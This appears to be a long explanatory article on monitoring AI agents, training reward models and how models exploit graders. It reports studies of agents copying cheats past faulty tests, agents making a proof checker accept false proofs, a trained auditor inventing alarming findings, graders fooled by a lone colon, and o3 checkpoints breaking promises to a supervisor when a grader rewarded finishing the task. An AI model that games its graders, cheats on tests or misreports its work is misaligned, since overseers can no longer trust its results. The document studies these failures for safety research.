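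GAVEL did worse on conversations the researchers had not written for the test. It flagged 0.8% of one public collection of harmless dialogues and 8.8% of another, UltraChat. At the higher rate, false alarms would far outnumber real detections wherever misuse is rare.

The rules may be part of the problem, because in most of the experiments an element counted as present if it appeared anywhere in the conversation. A user who asked about a tax return and later asked for a villain's threatening speech could therefore set off the tax-scam rule. Checking a shorter stretch of the conversation would avoid this but could miss scams that develop slowly.

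GAVEL added less than 1% to Mistral's running time, so it could check every conversation. The main experiments used models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and dialogues about misuse. Monitoring agents that run commands for hours would require different elements, such as using a credential without permission, and nobody has shown that GAVEL can recognise those reliably.

### Classifiers, rules and anomaly detectors

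OpenAI's filters for biological and cybersecurity misuse are classifiers for known bad behaviour. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns either subject, and a slower reasoning model then compares any flagged response with a list of prohibited kinds of help. Some of the fast classifiers use activations, so OpenAI must train them separately for each model.

The monitor for misaligned agents is broader, because it can judge an unfamiliar action by whether the user would have wanted it. But it too starts from a description of bad behaviour, which had 11 categories by September 2026. An anomaly detector would instead compare a session with a set of trusted ones.

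| Design | What it needs | What it tends to miss | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for known bad behaviour | Labelled examples or a written description | Kinds of harm that nobody anticipated | OpenAI's misuse filters and, more loosely, its agent monitor |
| Rule over activation features | Access to activations, examples of each feature, and a written rule | Harm that no rule covers or that involves unfamiliar features | Research software, such as GAVEL |
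| Detector of anything unusual | A trusted set that covers normal behaviour | Harm that resembles normal behaviour | Research tools, such as Hodoscope |

A developer can combine the designs, as Feng and colleagues did by adding anomaly scores to a guard model. For agents, an anomaly detector could select unflagged sessions for people to read, and these reviewers could turn their findings into new categories or rules.

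### When cheating spreads

An anomaly detector's trusted set can also become unreliable after deployment, because agents influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade code written specially to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

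Agents based on the model GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams, where each agent could see its teammates' previous submissions, labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Copying depended partly on the label, falling from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

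In one experiment, catching cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would help.

The effect depended on the model and the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission carried a label, one planted cheater was enough to start the spread. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds when the honest agents posted no warnings. But when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating would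 begin or spread in ordinary work.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents proving mathematical theorems, one of which discovered for itself how to make the checker accept false proofs. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for useful techniques. The cheating spread within 27 minutes, although about a quarter of the agents reported it.

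### A moving baseline

Vaid's results suggest that as cheating spreads through a group, any anomaly detector whose trusted set comes from the group's recent behaviour could start to classify cheating as normal. Vaid did not test anomaly detectors.

Suppose a detector measures one number, which averages 0 for honest work and 5 for cheating, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. The developer keeps refitting the detector to recent submissions without checking them for cheating. The table shows how far typical honest and cheating submissions would then lie from the mean of the whole set, in standard deviations of that set.

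| Share of recent submissions that cheat | Distance of a typical cheat | Distance of typical honest work |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 11% | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 94% | 0.2 | 3.0 |

With a threshold of 3, the detector would miss a typical cheat once 11% of submissions were cheats. At 94%, it would flag honest work as anomalous instead. A nearest-neighbour detector could fail even earlier. If it measured the distance to the tenth-closest of 1,000 recent submissions, ten similar cheats would make the next one look ordinary.

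Using many agents doesn't necessarily keep the baseline reliable, since they are often copies of one model. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson warns that misalignment caused by what agents encounter during their work may be correlated across copies. A whole group could then change at once.

The developer could instead keep a fixed set of sessions that people have checked. This would preserve the original standard, but new models, tools and tasks would gradually make harmless work look anomalous. Comparing each session with both the fixed set and a set of recent sessions would reveal this drift, because some sessions would look unusual only against the fixed set. A person would still have to decide whether the change was harmless.

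A classifier with a fixed definition of cheating avoids this problem because the definition stays the same however many agents cheat. Vaid used one that looked for signs such as code that named particular test inputs, and language models then checked the flagged submissions. But Vaid knew in advance what kind of cheating to look for. An anomaly detector would be most useful for catching an unfamiliar kind of cheating while it is still rare. That may not leave much time, because the cheating at DeepMind spread in less than the 30 minutes that OpenAI's March system allowed for reviewing a finished session.

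## Training a reward model from human comparisons

Anomaly detectors look for misbehaviour that a model has already learned, while a reward model helps determine what the model learns. Developers usually train the reward model on human comparisons because people can compare two answers more consistently than they can score each one.

### From choices to scores

The standard procedure has four steps:

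1. Have a language model write two or more answers to each of many prompts.
2. Show people the answers and ask which they prefer.
3. Copy the language model and replace its output layer, which predicts the next token, with a layer that gives a single number.
4. Adjust the copy's weights until its scores fit the choices people made.

The new layer is only a weighted sum. *CRISP* (2026), which describes a reward model for cultural propriety, gives it as:

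r(x, y) = w · h + b

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, h is the list of activations at the answer's last token, and w and b are learned during training. The last token's activations can carry information about the whole text because they depend on all the tokens before it.

The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, links the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

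Chess ratings work in much the same way. The difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. The loss for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the person's choice.

Suppose answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4. From the difference of 0.8, the model predicts that people will choose A 69% of the time. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator chose B, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17. Training then changes the gap between the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the choice the annotator didn't make. A label for A widens the gap in proportion to 0.31, and a label for B narrows it in proportion to 0.69. If 69% of annotators choose A, these changes balance and the gap stays at 0.8.

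Only the difference between two answers' scores affects the loss, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same losses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that two reward functions predict the same choices if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. A score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another therefore doesn't show that the first answer is better. Multiplying the scores does change the predictions. Doubling them would widen the gap from 0.8 to 1.6 and raise the predicted agreement to 83%.

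### Training the policy on the score

The developer now trains the policy, π, to score well without moving far from the model it started as, π_ref. For each prompt, the objective is to maximise:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over answers that the policy writes, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The penalty keeps the policy's answers varied, and keeps them similar to those on which the reward model learned to judge. The best possible policy has a simple form:

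π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy π* maximizes the objective because the objective can be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise.

Suppose the starting model writes answer A 10% of the time and answer B 90% of the time, with the same scores as before.

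| β | Probability of A (score 1.2) | Probability of B (score 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

With a weak penalty, a preference that only 69% of people share becomes a near-certainty in the policy's behaviour.

Nobody can calculate Z(x) for a real language model, since it is a sum over every possible answer. Developers therefore approach the optimum by reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid reinforcement learning. Rearranging the formula gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x), and subtracting one answer's score from another's cancels the last term. A developer can put the remaining expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and fit the policy to people's choices without a separate reward model. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, their method did at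 least as well as reinforcement learning.

### Backflips, summaries and instructions

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to modern neural networks. One task was to make a simulated one-legged robot do backflips, which are easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. A person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip repeatedly and land upright.

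The researchers also tried tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent. On simulated robots, 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as the real reward. But people had to keep making comparisons throughout training. When the researchers collected them only at the start, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

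OpenAI then applied the method to language. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Part of the improvement came from the trained policies writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered the preference for their summaries by about five percentage points.

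*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to general requests and produced InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all the prompts together, the reward model overfitted, or memorised its training data, because it was trained on each answer many times. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

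Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether the reward model had learned only the preferences of particular contractors. It was 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of contractors whose labels it had trained on, and 69.6% accurate for other contractors.

### A current reward model in detail

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes eight open reward models from the Chinese company Skywork AI, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. The models use the ordinary scoring layer and Bradley-Terry loss, so their improvement over earlier ones comes mainly from the data. The researchers gathered 40 million pairs of answers from more than 40 public collections. Language models wrote at least part of the text in over 99% of the pairs, and many of the labels were unreliable.

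In the first stage, people and language models worked through fewer than a million pairs in eight rounds. Language models described each pair, including how objective the choice was, what the user probably wanted and how to judge the answers. Annotators then checked a sample. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves.

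The researchers trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on pairs that people had checked. For each pair the model got wrong, they retrieved eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For each pair it got right, they retrieved fewer, depending on the model's confidence. Several language models then voted on labels for the new pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples, and the researchers repeated the process.

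The second stage was done without people. The researchers trained another reward model on only the human-checked pairs. From the remaining millions of pairs, they kept those whose original labels agreed with both this model and either the best reward model from the first stage or the language models. This left about 26 million pairs. For an experimental version of the largest reward model, they also added rejected pairs to the training data with their labels reversed.

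Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, roughly 100,000 in total. Each label cost $0.10 to $0.70.

Liu and colleagues evaluated the models on seven public benchmarks, most of which test whether a reward model gives the better answer a higher score. The main 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 and the experimental version 88.6, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. In an earlier trial, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs barely improved the results, but 290,000 filtered pairs were enough to beat the 70-billion-parameter model. The main model agreed with people on 81.2% of the comparisons in a private test set.

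The basic design has hardly changed since. In September 2026, *CRISP* used the same kind of scoring layer and loss, and *Patterning in Practice* still listed the Skywork scores for comparison. Many researchers work with far less data. *RRC* (2026), for example, trained its reward models on HelpSteer3, which has 40,500 labelled examples.

### When people disagree

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Experts can disagree about as often. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. A model trained on these labels can exceed 71.4%, which the paper treats as a practical ceiling, because it can learn the majority view. The experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs, so if they split two to one on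 the rest, a model that always predicted the majority would match a randomly chosen expert about 86% of the time.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same answer in 68% of them. This fell to 59% when they had first called an answer only slightly better, so the researchers tested their models only on pairs with a strong preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that in one widely used dataset, the typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts.

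The Bradley-Terry model converts annotators' comparisons into a gap between the answers' scores. If 70% of labels favour answer A over answer B, the best-fitting gap is log(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85. The gap is the same whether every annotator is unsure or 70% firmly want A and 30% firmly want B. If the starting model writes both answers equally often, the optimal policy with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1 writes A nearly 4,800 times as often as B. This is desirable if the minority labels were mistakes, but not if the minority had different needs.

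Christiano and colleagues corrected for plain mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability to 0.9 × sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) + 0.05. This keeps the loss from exceeding 3, whereas a mistake on a pair whose scores differ by 8 would otherwise produce a loss of about 8 and distort the scores. They also let people declare a tie, which they counted as half a choice for each answer.

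Circular preferences are harder to handle. Suppose three annotators rank answers from best to worst as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The Bradley-Terry model fits these comparisons best by giving all three answers the same score, which predicts a 50% split on every pair and hides the majorities.

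Liu and colleagues expect such cycles mainly among near-ties and subjective questions, and about a quarter of their pairs were subjective. Their filtering removes or reverses many conflicting labels, which makes the data more consistent but may remove minority preferences. In early experiments that they did not study thoroughly, reward models trained on opposing preferences tended to rely on superficial features such as formatting.

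Some datasets preserve disagreement between annotators. MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses, has four labels for each pair, two from people with a relevant graduate degree and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Its official labels combine these by majority vote.

### Hidden context

People comparing answers often disagree for reasons that are missing from the reward model's input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The reward model's input includes the answers but not the users' incomes, so it learns to give answers about the grant low scores.

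Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it gives an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But users prefer the answer that leaves it out in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores that answer higher by log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. The comparisons record which answer each user prefers but not how much it matters to them.

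Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data on random pairs, Bradley-Terry scores rank answers by their Borda count, the average probability that people prefer an answer to the alternatives. This is equivalent to a well-known voting rule, and annotators, like voters, can gain by misreporting their preferences. For example, someone who wants one answer to win can mark its closest rival as worse than everything else.

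They also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons alone. The rankings do match when hidden context affects all answers in the same way, as ordinary random error might. Average benefit is not always a better guide, however, because it could give a few people with extreme preferences too much influence.

Their partial remedy is to have the reward model output a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version, the output is a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the predicted choice is:

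P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a value. A large σ suggests that people judge the answer differently for reasons missing from the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in scores the answers explain.

They tested this on Anthropic's comparison data, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The answers explained 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data. When the researchers combined the two without saying which was which, the figure fell to 53%, so the method had detected that this information was missing.

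The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One answer in each pair was safe and the other harmful. The table includes a second version of their method, which spreads probability over a fixed list of scores. The cautious score is the value that the answer's score has only a 1% chance of falling below.

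| Reward model | Training data | Harmful answer scores higher | Agrees with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious score, since the average score did worse than the standard model. These figures describe the reward models' rankings, and the researchers did not use the models to train a chatbot.

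Later work adds information that comparisons lack. *RLBFF* (2025) describes reward models that take a stated principle along with the answer, so a user can choose what the model judges. These models outperformed Bradley-Terry models trained on the same amount of data. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen, 2026) also replaces the single score with a distribution, and uses labels of absolute quality to tie it to a fixed scale, which improved accuracy by 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. Both approaches depend on someone recording the extra information, so neither would help with the Pell Grant if nobody asked about income.

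### Answers that people cannot check

A label shows which answer the annotator believed was better. InstructGPT's contractors had not written most of the prompts and had to guess what the users wanted. On technical questions, annotators may also be unable to tell whether an answer is true, and then have to judge it by signs such as fluency, confidence and detail.

Suppose annotators compare a plain, correct answer with a polished, wrong one. If 40% of them spot the error and the rest choose the polished answer, the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher by log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but these mistakes all favour the polished answer, so more labels would only reinforce the wrong ranking. Training then pushes the policy towards answers that are polished but wrong.

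Stiennon and colleagues designed their labelling process after a related failure in an earlier OpenAI project, where annotators gave high ratings to model-written summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. For the new project, the researchers trained the annotators, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work. The annotators then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

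Liu and colleagues measured how much it helps to let annotators check answers. They trained reward models on the same starting data plus pairs that people had judged under different conditions.

| What annotators had | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No added pairs | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| A description of the task and what to look for | 72.1 |
| The description, a search engine and language models | 74.2 |

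In another test, people without language-model tools reproduced 81% of the project's human-checked labels on objective questions. Language models alone reproduced 75%, and language models guided by human-checked examples reproduced 93%. The comparison gives the last method an advantage, because annotators had used language models when making the original labels.

Tools are also limited when annotators lack the specialist knowledge to judge a pair. Liu and colleagues found that language models with tools were the only practical option for such pairs, short of hiring experts. Annotators then have to trust the model's judgement, which they may be no better able to check than the original answers.

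## Rewards from rubrics, tests and model graders

When annotators can't tell a correct answer from a merely polished one, collecting more of their comparisons doesn't help. Developers therefore also use automatic tests, language models that write out a judgement, lists of criteria, and scores for individual steps of reasoning. A policy trained on any of these may learn to satisfy the grader's checks instead of learning to do the task.

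### Automatic tests

An ordinary program can grade some answers. For a maths problem, it compares the policy's final answer with a stored correct one and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a coding task, it runs the policy's code on a set of tests and returns 1 if the code passes every test. Researchers call training on these scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The Chinese company DeepSeek made it famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it found that policies hack them in long training runs.

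DeepSeek's training method compares several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The passing attempts get an advantage of 1.73, so training makes them more likely, and the failing ones get −0.58, so training makes them less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the policy learns nothing from the problem.

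Running a check usually takes few resources. Most go into generating the attempts and building enough environments, which are tasks with software to act in and a way to score the result. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) estimates that current training uses about a million environments and that reinforcement learning now generally uses more computing power than pretraining. One recent model, Beam, made more than 100 million attempts in four weeks on about 10,500 chips.

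A test measures only what it checks, so code that recognises the test inputs and returns memorised outputs will pass, and a maths solution with the right answer but bad reasoning scores as well as a sound one. Tests can also reject correct work, as when a crude checker accepts only 0.5 and marks 1/2 wrong. In Vaid's experiments, the test was faulty and cheating was the only way to pass it.

### Language models that reason before scoring

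Language models can grade qualities that a program can't check, such as whether an explanation is clear. DeepSeek-GRM, published by DeepSeek in 2025, reads a prompt and one or more answers, writes principles for judging that particular request, criticises each answer, and then scores each from 1 to 10. DeepSeek trained it partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it gave the highest score to the answer already labelled as best, so its scores still depend on earlier judgements.

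A developer can run such a grader several times and add up the scores. Suppose three runs give answer A scores of 7, 6 and 8, and answer B scores of 5, 8 and 6. The second run alone would favour B, but the totals of 21 and 19 favour A. With 32 runs, the 27-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-GRM performed about as well as a 671-billion-parameter model that judged once. The extra accuracy takes much more computation, because an ordinary reward model reads an answer and outputs a number, while a grader that writes 500 tokens per judgement and runs 32 times produces 16,000 tokens for each set of answers.

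The policy can also influence the grader through the text it writes. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that language models often marked a response as correct when it consisted only of a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:".

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, encountered subtler reward hacking when they trained the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and uncover hidden behaviour. They first scored each investigation separately, either by how concerning its findings were or with a yes-or-no reward on models with planted behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

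Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, which proved more robust. Comparing answers makes exaggeration harder to reward, but it gave the auditor no reason to report that it had found nothing, so they also had to include harmless models to keep false alarms rare. These models made up half of the training in the best version, which scored 72.7 on audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6.

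### Rubrics

A rubric breaks the judgement into separate criteria. The grader, usually a language model, reads the prompt, the answer and the rubric, and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The usual score is:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and cᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a user who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. One answer says an occasional dose is low-risk for most people with healthy kidneys, warns about regular use, and suggests paracetamol. The other mentions the same dangers and alternative but calls the dangers small. It recommends the maximum dose every day until the pain stops, and tells the user to ask a pharmacist if they feel unwell.

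| Criterion | Weight | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mentions the risk to the kidneys | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Names an alternative, such as paracetamol | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Refers the user to a doctor or pharmacist | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Uses plain language | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 13 | 15 |

The dangerous answer scores 1.00 and the sensible one 0.87, even though every tick in the table is correct. The rubric checks whether an answer mentions certain facts, but not whether the advice follows from them. The developer could add a criterion worth −8 for recommending prolonged use without medical supervision. If the total is still divided by the sum of the positive weights, which is 15, the dangerous answer's score would fall to 7/15, or 0.47. But someone has to think of that mistake first, and the policy may learn a different one that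 the rubric doesn't penalise.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applied the method to medicine and science. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, working from a reference answer. Checking 16 answers against 10 criteria one at a time would take 160 judgements per prompt. The paper also tested giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall score per answer, which needs fewer judgements and worked better. But a developer can't see from the overall score exactly which criterion earned the points.

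### Scores for each step

A process reward model estimates the probability that each step of a solution is correct, given the problem and the steps before it. This helps locate errors in a long solution, which a single final score can't do. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to maths problems. A solution's score was the product of its steps' probabilities. Steps rated 0.99, 0.98, 0.60 and 0.97 would give a score of 0.56, and the third step would be the most likely to be wrong.

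OpenAI used these scores to pick the best of 1,860 attempts at each problem. The chosen solution was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% when the scores came from a reward model trained only on final results. Choosing among finished solutions is easier than supplying the reward in training, because the policy doesn't adapt to the scores.

A cheaper way to label steps is to have a model finish the solution many times from each step. If six of eight continuations started just before a step reach the correct answer, but only one of eight started just after it does, the step probably contains a mistake. At eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 extra continuations. The method can also give a wrong step a high score if the model usually corrects the error later.

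A policy can also exploit the way step scores are combined. If the developer multiplies them, 20 steps rated 0.98 each score 0.67 in total, while 5 bigger steps rated 0.95 each score 0.77, so the policy can gain by merging steps and showing less of its work. If the developer adds the scores instead, the policy can gain by padding the solution with obvious truths. DeepSeek tried step-level rewards while developing R1 and gave them up, partly because steps are hard to define in general reasoning and partly because of reward hacking.

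### What policies learn about their graders

A policy trained against thousands of graders may learn something general about them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The study came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming.

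Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always adds a line telling the software to skip difficult tests. The model may do this from habit, without reasoning about rewards. A reward-seeker may behave impeccably as long as it believes the grader rewards that, but problems arise when the grader is wrong, absent or no longer able to affect the model.

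Some models write out their reasoning about graders. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 (a copy of the model saved partway through training) was asked for a random odd number, alongside stray data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. It reasoned about the grader and returned 4. In tests for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, and their final actions targeted the grader in 39% to 42%. Bronson Schoen, one of the researchers, observed that models in coding environments search for a literal grader and also reason about what kind of grader a type of task is likely to have.

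Written reasoning is an unreliable measure, however, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it. Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8's activations in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Højmark and colleagues therefore measured how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

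### Why the beliefs must be opposed

The simplest experiment would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise that it is being tested. One model reasoned that it should follow the users' preference because graders would reward it for doing so, so it looked helpful but was seeking reward.

Højmark and colleagues instead changed the models' beliefs by further training on invented documents, a technique called synthetic document finetuning. They proceeded as follows:

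1. Describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer for-loops, a longer way to do the same thing.
2. Have a language model turn each side's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents describe what is rewarded and never how AI models respond, so that the trained model can't simply imitate them.
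3. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The grader gap is the share of comprehensions that the grader prefers minus the share that the users prefer.

| Model | Grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions | Grader gap |
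|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 90% | 20% | +70 points |
| Follows the users | 20% | 90% | −70 points |
| Likes comprehensions | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

If the documents mentioned only the grader's preference, a helpful model could look like one trying to please the grader, because it might infer that users want comprehensions too and write them for the users' sake. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in early trials. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which a fictional European law required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and complied. When the documents give the grader and the users opposing preferences, a model that shifts towards the grader's choice can't be doing so to serve the users.

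### Results on o3

The researchers applied the method to checkpoints from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They used three coding style choices with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors gracefully or stopping at once. They tested conflicts between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership, and the fictional European law.

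The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from early to late checkpoints, although the strength of the trend varied between tasks. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the gap between those two stayed comparatively flat, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to any authority they read about.

A preference for the grader's quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the work without that tool. In some documents, the grader preferred honesty and OpenAI's leadership preferred finishing the task, while in others these preferences were swapped. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

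| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues prefer to compare log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction. On that scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second task, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports, showed the same pattern.

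The late checkpoint was very honest after being taught that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described its developers as wanting the task finished. After being taught that the grader rewarded finishing the task, it broke promises 87% of the time, close to its rate before it saw any documents. Most of the gap between the two results therefore came from teaching it that the grader rewarded honesty. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because both drew attention to honesty.

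### How far to trust the measurement

To check the method, the researchers trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's measured gaps always favoured the authority it had learned to please. They also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. The hacking version of gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap of 86 points on comprehensions, compared with 33 for the original. A version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned hacking less thoroughly.

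The method can still give misleading results, because the two sets of documents might differ in some persuasive detail that nobody noticed. On some tasks, the models also rarely recalled what they had read. The o3 results come from unfinished checkpoints on particular tasks, so they don't establish how the released o3 behaves in conversation. A grader gap also doesn't show whether a model values approval for its own sake or uses it to protect another goal, because both motives lead to the same choices while a grader is present.

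The trend may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the study on Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with published checkpoints from before and after training on verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, but it is evidence against the idea that such training always produces reward-seekers.

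### How a trait spreads during training

Some researchers explain changes like those in o3 with the mathematics of natural selection. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection AI, predicts how common a behaviour will become from its frequency before reinforcement learning and its advantage under the reward. With group-based advantages like DeepSeek's, a simple version of the calculation is:

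change in p per batch = κη × p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀) / σ

Here p is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, r₁ and r₀ are the average rewards with and without it, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and κη is a constant that sets the speed of learning. Suppose the behaviour adds 0.2 to the reward and σ is 0.4. At p = 1%, the change per batch is about 0.005κη. At p = 50%, it is 0.125κη, about 25 times as large. A rare behaviour can therefore spread slowly for a long time and then much faster, though it can't spread if it never occurs.

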